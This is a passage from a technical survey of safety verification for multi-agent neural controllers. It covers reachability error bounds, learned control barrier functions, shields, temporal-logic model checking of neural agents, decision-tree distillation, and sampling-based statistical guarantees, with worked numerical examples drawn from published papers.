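In the nine-dimensional problem, the pursuer tries to make any two of the three vehicles collide. The learned unsafe set is larger than the union of the pairwise unsafe sets. When the pursuer starts in the additional region, it forces the two evaders to collide with each other. The same start appears safe under the pairwise sets alone, so the network has found a leaky corner.

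### Bounding the error

A network with a small error in V may classify a dangerous state as safe. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability* (2024) proves that, under technical assumptions, the network converges to the true V everywhere if the training loss goes to zero. In practice, training stops at a loss above zero, and the theorem gives no error bound for that case.

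Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct the network after training. They simulate the controller that follows from the learned V, and look for the highest learned value δ among the starting states from which this controller fails. Only states with a learned value above δ then count as safe. Their algorithm draws N random states above the current δ, raises δ to the highest value that failed, and repeats until a round has no failures. If

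N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1),

then with confidence 1 − β at most a fraction ε of the remaining set is unsafe. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶ this takes 75,683 runs per round. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula.

They applied this to three cooperating cars with nine joint dimensions and left worst-case disturbances for future work. The correction removed 26% of the learned safe set, compared with 0% and 10% for two three-dimensional problems. Of a million further runs from the remaining set, 5 ended in a collision. The guarantee is an average over the set, so it allows a small region in which every run fails. Because δ is the same everywhere, one badly learned region shrinks the safe set in all the others. In a deliberately undertrained example, correcting ten groups of states separately enlarged the safe set by 35%.

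*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) gives the same type of guarantee for its learned functions. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) aims for a stronger one. It proves a bound on how much the network violates the equation throughout the region, not just at sampled points, and uses it to bound the network's distance from the true V. This second bound gives one set guaranteed to contain the tube and another guaranteed to lie inside it.

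Recent work also applies learned value functions to harder systems. *NeHMO* (2025) learns one for several robot arms that each plan their own motion. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) compares methods on a 10-dimensional quadrotor flying among spheres. It measures the share of runs that collide after starting in a state the method had marked as safe. DeepReach, trained separately for each scene, had a share between 0.10% and 13.2%, depending on the scene. The new method's share was between 0.004% and 0.16%, but among dense obstacles it marked only 79% of the reference safe set as safe. The quadrotor is alone in these scenes, so the results don't cover obstacles that react.

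## Learned barrier functions and shields

Solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation yields a safe set, but only for systems with a few state dimensions. A *barrier function* describes a safe set that an engineer or a training algorithm proposes, and one can check it state by state without computing trajectories. For a *shield*, a computer works out in advance which actions are safe in each of finitely many situations. Both can correct a neural policy's actions during operation.

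### The barrier condition

Let h be a function of the state and let S be the set of states with h(x) ≥ 0. For a closed loop that moves according to dx/dt = f(x), h is a barrier function if every state in S satisfies

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0, with dh/dt = ∇h · f(x),

where α is a positive constant. The value of h may fall, but no faster than α times its current value. With α = 0.5 per second, h can fall by at most 1 per second when it equals 2, and it cannot fall at all when it equals 0. It follows that h at time t is at least e^(−αt) times its starting value, so a run that starts in S stays there. If h is also negative at every forbidden state, the system is safe for all time. *A Scalable Decentralized Event-Triggered Topology-Switching Protocol for Verifiable Safe Control* (2026) gives a more general form, in which any continuous, strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero can replace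 αh.

The set S is an inductive invariant, and in discrete time the condition becomes h(next) ≥ (1 − a)h(now), with a between 0 and 1. Take the follower that corrects half of its spacing error at each step, with a network error of at most 0.1. The function

h(g) = 0.2 − |g − 3|

is non-negative exactly for gaps from 2.8 to 3.2. If the gap is off by y now, it is off by at most ½y + 0.1 at the next step, so the next value of h is at least 0.1 − ½y, which is half the current value. The condition holds with a = ½.

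A *control barrier function* has to meet the weaker requirement that in each state, some allowed action satisfies the condition. Like the Hamilton-Jacobi value function, it does not show that a trained policy chooses such an action. The two functions are closely related. In the earlier example of two vehicles approaching at speed v, the value g − v²/4 stays constant under full braking against the worst opponent, so it is a control barrier function for every α. The gap g alone is not, because no braking is strong enough when the gap is small and the closing speed is high.

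A control barrier function can correct a policy through a *safety filter*, which replaces the proposed action with the nearest one that satisfies the barrier condition. Suppose a follower sets its speed directly and must stay at least 1 unit behind its leader, so h = g − 1, where g is the gap between them. At a gap of 3 and with α = 0.5, the gap may close at no more than 1 unit per second. If the leader drives at 1 unit per second and the network proposes 4, the filter outputs 2. When the equations of motion are linear in the action, the condition is a linear inequality and the filter solves a quadratic program, which takes little time for a single vehicle.

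### Sharing the condition among agents

A single barrier function for a whole team would depend on the joint state. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, instead give each agent i a function hᵢ of its own state sᵢ and its observation oᵢ, which lists the states of its neighbours. Its rate of change has two parts:

dhᵢ/dt = ∇ₛhᵢ · fᵢ(sᵢ, uᵢ) + ∇ₒhᵢ · doᵢ/dt.

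The agent controls the first part through its action uᵢ, while the second depends on how its neighbours move. If every agent starts with hᵢ ≥ 0 and keeps satisfying its condition, no agent ever enters its dangerous set. The smallest of the hᵢ is then a barrier function for the whole team.

One way to handle the neighbours' part is to divide the condition among the robots. Suppose two robots on a line must stay at least 1 unit apart, with h = g − 1, where g is the gap, and α = 1. At a gap of 3, the condition lets them close at up to 2 units per second in total. If each takes half, each may approach at up to 1 unit per second without knowing what the other will do. Near a wall or a pedestrian, the robot has to satisfy the whole condition itself because it can't assign them a share.

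Fixed halves also rule out actions that the full condition allows. If the second robot drives away at 5 units per second, the full condition would let the first one follow at 7, but its half limits it to 1. An agent with several neighbours must satisfy one inequality for each, and with limited actuators there may be no action that satisfies them all, as in the corridor example of the previous section.

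### Training a policy and a barrier together

Qin and colleagues train two networks, one for the policy and one for the barrier function, with a common loss. For each sampled situation, the loss adds a penalty if

- h is below 0.01 in a starting state,
- h is above −0.01 in a dangerous state, or
- dh/dt + αh is below 0.01 where h is non-negative.

They estimate dh/dt from the change in h between two successive time steps, which automatically includes the neighbours' motion. A further term, with weight 0.1, pulls the action towards that of a conventional controller that heads for the goal. They collect training data by running the current policies, with random actions 5% of the time, so the samples resemble what the policies encounter. Both networks combine the neighbours by taking a maximum, so they accept any number of them.

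During operation, an agent can use the learned barrier to adjust its action. If the barrier condition fails, the agent changes the action in small steps until the condition holds or the iterations run out. Qin and colleagues trained the networks with eight simulated drones and tested them with up to 1,024, giving each extra drone a copy. The table gives the *safety rate*, here the share of time that an agent spends at a safe distance from the others.

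| Drones in the test | Maze, networks alone | Maze, with adjustment | Tunnel, networks alone | Tunnel, with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.92% | 99.98% |
| 32 | 98.69% | 99.87% | 98.66% | 99.88% |
| 1,024 | 97.41% | 99.56% | 97.27% | 99.46% |

In a team of 1,024 drones, a 99.56% safety rate means that four or five are too close to another at an average moment, compared with about 27 when the drones do not adjust their actions. The drones adjusted their actions in about 10% of steps with 8 drones and 17% with 1,024. Qin and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee complete safety, because a network can satisfy the conditions on every training sample and violate them elsewhere.

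### Graph barrier functions

The next methods use graph neural networks. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) gives all agents one shared barrier function of the local graph, and its safety theorem covers a fixed number of agents. In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) extend the theorem to teams of any size. Their definition of a graph barrier function h requires every agent to satisfy the barrier condition, given the actions its neighbours' policies choose. It also requires that an agent exactly at the edge of the sensing range affect neither the value nor the slope of h.

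When a team is not fixed, the barrier function h gains inputs whenever a new neighbour comes into range. The barrier condition limits only gradual change, so it would not prevent h from jumping from 0.5 to −0.2 at that moment. A function avoids the jump if it multiplies each neighbour's contribution by a weight that fades smoothly to zero at the edge of the range.

Zhang and colleagues also change the training in two ways. First, Qin and colleagues train the policy to stay close to a controller that ignores collisions, so the safety terms and the goal term of the loss conflict. GCBF+ instead uses the current barrier function to compute the safe actions closest to that controller's, jointly for all agents, and trains the policy to imitate them. The policy can then meet both goals at once, so the loss can in principle reach zero. Second, because a drone that is not yet in a collision may be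 moving too fast to stop in time, GCBF+ labels a state safe only if the current policy avoids collisions for the next 32 steps, about a second. When the researchers shortened this to 4 steps, the safety rate dropped.

Training takes about three hours with 8 agents and 8 obstacles. In tests with 1,024 agents and up to 128 obstacles, more than 98% of the agents reached their goals without collision. These agents had linear dynamics, and the space contained about one unit of area or two units of volume per agent. Results were worse in denser scenes and with nonlinear dynamics. For a realistic model of a small quadrotor, the success rate was above 55%, compared with less than 10% for the 2023 method. The safety rate stayed above 80% across the crowded tests with more than 1,000 agents.

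These safety rates are not comparable with the earlier ones, because GCBF+ reports the share of agents that never collide during a run. One brief contact is enough to classify an agent as unsafe, but it would barely change an average over time. At a rate of 80%, about 200 of 1,024 agents collide at least once.

Zhang and colleagues also flew real quadrotors. Six quadrotors exchanged places in 32 trials without a collision. If the trials are independent, the collision rate could still be as high as 9% per trial, at 95% confidence. In another flight, the quadrotors avoided an obstacle that a person carried through the group.

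Later work relaxes some of the requirements. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, train teams whose equations of motion are unknown and which have no goal-seeking controller to start from. Their method relies on the fact that any fixed policy supplies its own barrier function, which is the smallest safety margin that will occur from now on if the agents keep following that policy. This minimum covers fewer future moments as time passes, so it can never fall. The method learns it from simulated runs, much as reinforcement learning estimates future reward. Safety rates were close to 100% with 3, 5 and 7 agents. Results still depended on the constant a in the barrier condition. The trained policy was unsafe with a = 1.2, which allows h to become negative in a single step, and overly cautious with a = 0. *Capability-Conditioned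 Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (2026) extends graph barrier functions to mixed teams by giving the networks a description of what each robot can do.

### What the guarantee requires

The theorems behind these methods are proofs, but the trained networks do not automatically meet their premises. Four of them are easy to miss.

1. *The barrier condition holds at every state in the set, not just at the samples.* An agent with four state variables and four neighbours has 20 inputs, so samples can cover only a tiny part of the possible combinations. A violation does not have to cause a collision, since h may fall too fast for a moment while it is still large. But it breaks the proof, and at h = 0 it lets the system leave the set.
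2. *The neighbours follow the same rule.* A GCBF+ agent does not know its neighbours' actions. Its condition holds only if they run the policy that they ran in training. This is an assume-guarantee contract, so the person carrying the obstacle was outside it, and the successful flight is a test result.
3. *The actuators are strong enough.* With α = 1, a hand-designed filter often asked for more acceleration than the drones had, and its safety rate fell. With α = 0.1 it was about as safe as GCBF+, but far fewer agents reached their goals.
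4. *Neighbours entering the sensing range cause no jump.* In GCBF+ the weights of distant neighbours approached zero during training without a specific penalty. The formula that produces them, however, always gives positive numbers, so the weights are never exactly zero and a small jump remains.

Continuous-time theorems also assume that the filter reacts continuously. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that brakes as hard as possible when no action satisfies the condition. The filter's original paper proves it safe, but its safety rate in their tests was slightly below 100%. They suspect that the 0.03-second time step is the cause.

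A verifier could in principle check the first premise for given networks. In discrete time, it would search for a state with h(x) ≥ 0 at which h(next) − (1 − a)h(x) is negative. For ReLU networks and linear dynamics, this is a MILP that contains the policies once and the barrier function twice. For GCBF+, the problem is the size of the MILP. With four neighbours and a goal, one evaluation of the barrier network uses about 6,900 hidden neurons, while the 50-step proof for a simple car model involved a policy with 500. The neighbours' actions also depend on their own neighbours, so the check has to include those agents too. The GCBF+ paper calls formal verification of its method "difficult, if not impossible".

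Marzari and colleagues note that learned certificates change what must be verified but don't remove the need for verification. With a certificate, one proves a property of the policy and certificate together over a single step, instead of a property of the policy alone over a long horizon. This is usually preferable, but it still requires neural network verification.

### Barrier functions that a verifier has checked

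*Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) builds verification into training. Each agent has a neural barrier function for safety and a neural *Lyapunov function*, a measure of distance from the goal that must shrink over time. Training starts from a policy learned by reinforcement learning or imitation. A neural network verifier then searches for states that violate the conditions on these functions. The training algorithm uses these counterexamples to correct the networks, and the process repeats.

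The conditions are local. Each agent observes only a limited number of its nearest neighbours, and its barrier condition reads

dhᵢ/dt ≥ μᵢᵢhᵢ + Σⱼ μᵢⱼhⱼ,

where j runs over the current neighbours and the weights μᵢⱼ of the neighbours cannot be negative. When hᵢ reaches zero, the first term vanishes and the others are non-negative as long as the neighbours are safe. So hᵢ cannot fall below zero, and the same is true of every agent. The verifier therefore handles one neighbourhood at a time. The method also allows for a difference between the model of the motion and the real motion.

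The Lyapunov condition has the same form with the inequality reversed, and it allows agents to make way for one another. Let Vᵢ measure agent i's distance from its goal, and suppose that two agents satisfy

dV₁/dt ≤ −2V₁ + V₂ and dV₂/dt ≤ −2V₂ + V₁.

If V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 5, V₁ may rise by up to 3 per unit of time, so agent 1 can move away from its goal while agent 2 is far from its own. Both still converge because the matrix of these weights has negative eigenvalues, −1 and −3.

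To reach larger teams, Zhou and colleagues reuse networks and certificates from a small system in a large one whose agents have the same local structure. The safety proof carries over easily because it only needs the signs of the neighbours' weights, but convergence depends on the whole matrix. If ten agents in a row each use the weights above for themselves and their neighbours on both sides, the largest eigenvalue rises from −1 to −0.08. The agents still converge, but convergence can be more than ten times slower. If each agent's weight for itself is −3 instead of −2, the largest eigenvalue stays below −1 for any number of agents.

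Zhou and colleagues tested the method in simulations of robot teams and vehicle platoons. They know of no earlier certified neural controllers for large interconnected systems that cover both safety and convergence with cooperation among the agents. An earlier method they discuss verified stability for platoons but not safety.

### A shield as the solution of a game

A shield checks each action the network proposes without changing the network itself. To compute one, an engineer divides the states into finitely many cases and lists, for every case and action, all cases that may come next. The computer then treats this as a game in which the agent chooses an action and the environment picks the worst outcome. It starts with all cases that are not forbidden and repeatedly deletes those in which every action may lead out of the remaining set, until nothing changes. In each remaining case, the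 shield allows only the actions guaranteed to keep the agent in the set. The technique belongs to *reactive synthesis*, which Manganaris and colleagues describe as generating programs that continuously respond to inputs from their environment.

Suppose a follower's speed v is 0, 1, 2 or 3 units per step. At each step it may change its speed by at most 1, and then it moves forward by its new speed. The leader moves forward 0, 1 or 2 units per step. Gaps are whole numbers, and a gap of zero or less is a collision.

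- *First round.* A follower at speed 2 can only slow to 1, so it may crash from a gap of 1. At speed 3 it still moves at least 2 units, so gaps of 1 and 2 are lost.
- *Second round.* At speed 3 and a gap of 3, slowing to 2 may leave a gap of 1 at speed 2. The first round deleted that case, so this one goes too.
- *Third round.* Nothing changes.

The follower is safe with a gap of at least 1 at speeds 0 and 1, at least 2 at speed 2, and at least 4 at speed 3. If it drives at speed 2 with a gap of 5 and the network proposes speed 3, the gap could shrink to 2, which is less than the 4 required at speed 3. The shield therefore replaces the proposed speed with 2.

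This calculation does not involve the network, so the network can be any size, and a new version needs no new proof. For continuous motion, the list of next states must include every state that can occur, which requires the same over-approximation used to compute reachable sets.

### Shields for teams

A joint shield for a team must account for combinations of the agents' actions. With 10 actions each, two agents have 100 joint actions, four have 10,000 and six have a million. If each of the six agents can be in 100 cells, there are 10¹² joint states, and the game has 10¹⁸ state-action pairs to examine.

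*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj et al., 2021) compares a joint shield with *factored* shields, each of which covers one part of the joint state space and is responsible only for the agents currently there. Both kinds kept the agents safe during learning without making the learned policies worse, and the factored shields scaled better with the number of agents. With ten actions per agent, a shield responsible for at most two agents must handle only 100 joint actions, whatever the size of the team. This advantage depends on the agents spreading out, because if a team of six gathers in one region, that region's shield must handle a million joint actions, as a joint shield would.

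Factored shields still decide for several agents at once, so these agents have to share their states and proposed actions. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, split a joint shield into one shield per agent that works without communication. Suppose two robots meet at a crossing and the joint shield forbids only the combination in which both go. Each robot may go if the other waits, but if each had a separate shield that let it go, both might go at once. Separate shields are safe only if every combination of the actions they allow is safe. The first robot may then choose freely, but the second has to wait, even when the first one waits too.

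In several tasks, agents with such separate shields performed about as well as agents with the joint shield. But the method still requires computing the joint shield first. Marzari and colleagues, who cite this work, note that shields for learned policies have so far worked mainly in small, discrete environments.

In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling avoid the joint game by computing a shield for each agent on the assumption that the other agents keep their guarantees. A proof rule then combines these guarantees into one for the team. The follower's shield above can be used this way because it assumes only that the vehicle in front never reverses, which every follower guarantees since its speed is never negative. If gaps of 20 or more count as one case, the shield has 80 cases, and nine followers behind one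 leader can all use copies of it. A joint shield for the nine would have 80⁹ cases, about 10¹⁷. In two case studies, a platoon of cars and a chemical plant, the approach cut computing time from hours to seconds. Agents trained with their shields also learned better policies from the same amount of training.

### Deadlock, caution and wrong models

| | Barrier filter | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| States and actions | Continuous | Finitely many cases |
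| Source of the safe set | A formula or a trained network | An exhaustive game |
| Main cost | Proving the condition, if h is a network | Grows exponentially with the number of state variables |
| Correction during operation | A small optimisation problem | Looking up the allowed actions |

Neither method ensures that agents reach their goals. If two robots have to swap places on a line, they move towards each other until h is zero, and then the safe action closest to each robot's intended action is to stand still. Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that such deadlocks can arise because a filter minimises only the correction at the current instant. In the GCBF+ tests, fewer agents reached their goals as the area became more crowded. A policy trained with rewards alone got nearly all agents to their goals, but many more of them collided. A shield against collisions doesn't ensure progress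 either, because it always allows all the robots to wait at the crossing. Requiring each robot to cross eventually makes the game larger. The Lyapunov functions of Zhou and colleagues address the problem directly, provided that suitable functions exist for the task.

Caution also reduces performance when there is no deadlock. In the GCBF+ tests, the filter that brakes hard whenever no action satisfies its condition was almost perfectly safe, but few of its agents reached their goals. In the platoon, the shield makes the follower keep 4 units of distance at speed 3 because the leader might stop. If the leader were guaranteed to brake gradually, the follower could keep a shorter gap, but the shield would rely on a stronger assumption.

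The most serious objection is that the guarantee applies only to the model. Like the contract in the two-vehicle example, the shield above does not cover a leader that reverses. An engineer who knows that the leader can reverse can add that move to the game. Because the follower cannot back away, the computer then deletes a gap of 1 from the safe cases, then a gap of 2, and so on until no case is left. This correctly shows that no shield can protect this follower.

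## Properties beyond collision avoidance: temporal logic and strategic ability

Agents can avoid collisions without making progress, like the robots described earlier that wait at a crossing forever. Engineers may therefore also want to prove that a robot eventually reaches its goal, that a platoon always returns to its formation, or that an aircraft can keep its distance whatever another pilot does.

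Reachable sets answer such questions only in special cases. If the whole set at step 20 lies inside the goal, every run has reached it by then. But the sets do not record which states belong to the same run. Suppose a team can start either in or out of formation. Whether it always switches at the next step or never switches, the reachable set contains both states at every step. In the first case every run keeps returning to formation, while in the second a run that starts out of formation stays out.

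### Formulas about runs and about choices

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) describes single runs, and a system satisfies a formula if every possible run does. Its main operators are □ ("at every step from now on") and ◇ ("now or at some later step"). For the gap g between a leader and its follower, the formula

□◇(2.8 ≤ g ≤ 3.2)

reads "at every step, the gap is between 2.8 and 3.2 now or will be later". The gap may leave this range any number of times, but it cannot stay outside forever. With the operators swapped, ◇□(2.8 ≤ g ≤ 3.2) means that from some step on the gap never leaves the range again. Collision avoidance is the simpler formula □(g > 0).

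*Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL) adds the question of who can bring an outcome about. As *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (2024) explains, ⟪A⟫ means that the agents in coalition A have a strategy that enforces the outcome regardless of what all other agents do. For two aircraft, the ownship and an intruder,

⟪own⟫X⁵ safe

reads "the ownship has a strategy that makes the situation safe after five steps, whatever the intruder does".

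Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor with two lanes, and each picks a lane at the same moment. Neither robot can guarantee a safe pass alone, so ⟪1⟫X safe is false, but they can do so together, so ⟪1, 2⟫X safe is true. Robot 2 also can't force a collision, because whichever lane it picks, the other lane is free. In ATL, this weaker statement is ⟦2⟧X safe.

For agents that follow explicit rules, software can check even richer formulas. *ATL\*AS* (2025) handles formulas about strategies for achieving any LTL goal, over finite and infinite runs.

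### Two aircraft with neural advisers

*Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) applies ATL to agents with neural networks. Each agent has a ReLU network that produces a percept and a hand-written rule that lists the allowed actions. Kouvaros and colleagues later used the same kind of agent in their proofs for any number of agents. The equations of motion must be piecewise linear so that an MILP can represent a complete step exactly.

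The test case is the climb-or-descend adviser from the first section, but now both aircraft carry it and can manoeuvre. Each adviser consists of nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, each with seven hidden layers of 45 neurons. Each pilot receives the advisory as a percept and then chooses between two accelerations.

To check ⟪own⟫Xᵏ safe, the verifier searches for a start from which the ownship has no strategy that guarantees safety at step k. From such a start, the intruder has a harmful reply to every ownship action. The MILP therefore contains one copy of the next state for each ownship action, and binary variables in each copy select the intruder's reply. Each copy branches again for each ownship action at the next step. A five-step formula has 32 final states, all of which must be unsafe, and 124 copies of the transition, each containing the networks of both aircraft.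 If the program has no solution, the formula holds from every allowed start.

The tool, VenMAS, can also split this program into many smaller ones and stop as soon as one has a solution. Splitting was faster for some starting altitudes and slower for others. The table gives the times in seconds for the single program. A dash means no answer within an hour.

| Intruder's altitude relative to the ownship (feet) | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
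|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 303 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.08 | 4.17 | 994 | – | – |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 3.20 | 9.63 |
| 90 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 3.40 | 9.22 |

Checks that split the program never got past three steps from any start. The aircraft start 25 seconds before they lose horizontal separation, so even the longest check ends 20 seconds before they could collide. "Safe" here means only that the altitudes differ by more than 100 feet at that one step. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) describes such solver-based methods as sound and complete but often impractical because they scale badly. Alessio Lomuscio co-authored both papers.

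Like a Hamilton-Jacobi value, a positive answer shows only that good choices exist, not that a real pilot makes them. The definition of a strategy also lets an agent choose different actions in joint states that look identical to it, so the formula can be true even if a pilot would need information the cockpit does not show.

### Agents with memory and runs without an end

A *recurrent* network passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next, so its action can depend on everything it has observed so far. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) verify LTL formulas for teams of such agents. They add the hidden states to the joint state, which makes the team an ordinary closed loop with more variables.

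An algorithm can always decide whether a formula with a step limit holds, because all the steps fit into one MILP. Without a limit, no algorithm can decide every case, since a recurrent network can simulate any computer program. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021) claimed in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* that the problem is also undecidable for agents without memory. Hosseini and colleagues found that the proof wrongly builds a discontinuous function from finitely many ReLUs, which can only produce continuous functions. The claim should still hold, because the environment can store whatever a recurrent network would keep in its memory.

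A finite computation can still settle some infinite runs:

- *Unrolling.* If every run reaches the goal within k steps, ◇goal is true. A single collision within k steps makes □(no collision) false.
- *Lassos.* Suppose a run returns to a joint state it has already been in, hidden states included, without reaching the goal. It can then repeat the loop forever, so ◇goal is false.
- *Inductive invariants.* These prove □ formulas, as the section on error growth explained.

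The published lasso algorithm can report a lasso that does not exist. It computes the states that runs can occupy after t steps without having reached the goal, and reports a lasso if this set overlaps the set for an earlier step. But the sets can also overlap because different runs pass through the same state at different times. For example, if a robot starts anywhere between 0 and 5 and moves 1 unit per step towards a goal at 100, the sets for steps 0 and 1 are [0, 5] and [1, 6]. These overlap, yet no run repeats a state and every run reaches the goal. A correct test must require that a single run visits the same state twice. A MILP can express this because it contains all the states of a run as variables.

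In the experiments, the tool checked formulas without a time bound only for single agents. It proved that a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons keeps a pole balanced on a cart forever, taking less than 12 seconds for each of four angle limits. For a policy with one layer of 32 neurons, two of the four checks timed out after 10,000 seconds. The printed formula limits the pole's lean in only one direction, which may be a misprint.

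Hosseini and colleagues also sped up step-limited checks by first computing interval bounds. These bounds show that some neurons are always on or always off, so the MILP doesn't need binary variables for them. For a simulated lunar lander with two recurrent layers of 32 neurons, a ten-step check took 396 to 553 seconds with the bounds and 1,392 to 2,241 seconds without them.

The team experiments had two and four agents, each with two recurrent layers of 8 neurons, which had to spread out over an equal number of landmarks. One formula requires agent 1 to keep returning to a landmark, and the other requires it to reach a landmark and stay there. Each operator covers at most nine steps, so a formula covers up to 18, and the solving time grew almost exponentially with this step limit. According to the printed formulas, the agent satisfies the requirement to stay but not the requirement to return,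 which is impossible because an agent that stays at a landmark also keeps returning to it. The two labels are probably swapped.

### Games with neural perception

The formulas so far contain no probabilities. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, study games between two agents, or two coalitions, with opposite aims. The agents perceive a continuous environment through neural classifiers, and their actions have partly random effects. The algorithm approximates the *value* of the game, the expected reward that one side can guarantee against the best opponent, and finds strategies that nearly achieve it.

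An agent can sometimes guarantee more by choosing at random. If one robot in the two-lane corridor wants to pass and the other wants to block it, the second may block whichever lane the first commits to. If the first robot picks its lane by tossing a coin, it guarantees a safe pass with probability ½.

The calculation is finite because a classifier has only finitely many outputs and so divides the environment into finitely many regions. Under certain restrictions on the rewards and the motion, the estimated value is constant on each of finitely many regions too. The algorithm improves its estimate V by repeating

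V(s) ← value of the one-step game with payoffs r(s, a) + βE[V(s′)],

where a is the joint action, r the reward, s′ the next state and β < 1 a factor that discounts later rewards. Each repetition may divide the regions further. The example has two cars that compete for two parking spots, with a classifier that divides the area into 16 cells.

Vehicles rarely have exactly opposite aims. *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives each agent its own reward and computes *equilibria*, in which no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. The definition covers any number of agents, and one case study is the pair of aircraft with neural advisers. The paper shows that working backward from the last step can select an arbitrarily bad equilibrium. Optimising over the whole tree of possible runs avoids this but scales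 poorly, so the paper also gives an approximation. An equilibrium protects an aircraft only as long as the other pilot acts in their own interest, so it gives no guarantee against a pilot who makes a mistake.

Both papers assume that every agent knows the complete state. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, drop this assumption for one of two agents. In a follow-up, *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2024), a pursuer knows only which of nine cells it is in, while the evader knows both positions. A capture is worth 100, discounted by 30% per step. Within a two-hour time limit, the method bounded the value of the game between 5.07 and 6.07. This value alone does not determine how likely a capture is, because a certain capture after eight steps and an immediate capture with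 probability 5.8% would both be worth 5.8.

In all these games, the networks only perceive, and the algorithm computes the strategies, so the results do not verify a trained policy.

### Replacing the network with a decision tree

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal start from trained policies for drones that move on a 20 × 20 grid, exchange messages from a vocabulary of 128, and have 200 steps to capture three fixed targets. For each drone, they train a decision tree to imitate the network, using 100,000 recorded decisions. The trees have about 1,800 branching points each and choose the same action as the network in 97.9% of held-out cases.

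They translate the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in finite random systems. The properties are formulas with probabilities. For example,

P≤0.01[◇collision]

reads "the probability that a collision ever happens is at most 1%". For five drones, the trees met 16 of 18 such properties (88.9%), including all five safety properties, and the collision probability was 0.3%. The calculation took 52 minutes. For seven drones it took 3 hours and 46 minutes, and the collision probability was 0.41%. A collision means two drones in the same cell, so two neighbours that swap cells in one step do not count.

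The count of 16 is doubtful. Two of the properties, as printed, both describe the capture of all three targets within 200 steps, but the one with a 70% threshold is counted as met and the one with a 50% threshold is counted as failed, at 43.8%.

The collision figure of 0.41% for the trees is an estimate. PRISM analyses one pair of drones at a time, and the sum over all pairs bounds the risk for the team. Each pair's model uses 1,000 simulated episodes to estimate how the other drones behave. Farooq and Iqbal put the resulting error at up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for the 21 pairs among seven drones. They state that the total remains well below 1%, but adding 1.68 points to 0.41% gives 2.09%.

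The remaining step is to extend the bound from the tree to the network. If the two disagree on a fraction ε of decisions and an episode has H steps, the network's collision probability is at most the tree's plus H × ε. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, the bound is 4.2, which is uninformative because probabilities never exceed 1. The bound is this large because each drone's tree and network disagree about four times per episode, and any of these disagreements might lead to a collision. To keep the bound below 1%, they could disagree on at most 0.0035% of decisions.

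Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that the bound is useless in practice and support this step with tests. Drones controlled by the networks collided in 0.2% of 10,000 simulated episodes, close to the 0.3% calculated for the trees. The rates of capturing all targets differed by 4.4 percentage points. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two cells, which may explain why the collision figures match so well.

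These tests provide evidence about the networks, but that evidence does not depend on the trees. The proof about the trees does not apply to the networks, and the claim that the networks rarely collide rests on simulation, which a later section covers. An engineer can still use the trees to trace which conditions lead to a collision. The trees could also fly the drones in place of the networks. PRISM would then analyse the controller actually in use, but the drones would achieve slightly fewer full captures, and the model of the neighbouring drones would still come from samples.

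## Statistical guarantees from simulated or recorded runs

When no verifier can handle the networks or the equations of motion, engineers can still run the system, in simulation or in the field, and calculate what the results imply about the next run. The number of runs needed does not have to grow with the size of the networks or the team, but the guarantee is weaker than the proofs discussed so far.

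The difference shows in the earlier example of a follower, 3 units behind its leader, that copies each move with an error of up to 0.1 units. Over 50 steps, one can make three claims about it:

- *For every run.* A collision is possible from step 30 on.
- *With a given probability, under a stated random model.* If the errors are independent from step to step and average zero, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of a collision below 0.013%.
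- *With a given confidence, after a number of sampled runs.* If 59 simulated runs contain no collision, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of such runs collide. If more than 5% did, 59 clean runs in a row would occur less than 5% of the time, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

The 0.013% figure assumes that the errors are independent, and a neural network easily violates that assumption. A network returns the same output for the same input, so a follower behind a leader driving at constant speed may repeat the same error at every step until the vehicles collide. The result from the 59 sampled runs requires no assumption about the errors, but it does not cover leaders that drive differently from those in the simulation.

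A *probabilistic reachable set* at level 1 − ε has a probability of at least 1 − ε of containing the states of all agents at every step of a random run. A 95% guarantee for each step separately is much weaker, because a different 5% of runs could leave the set at each of 20 steps, and then no run would stay inside throughout.

### Conformal prediction

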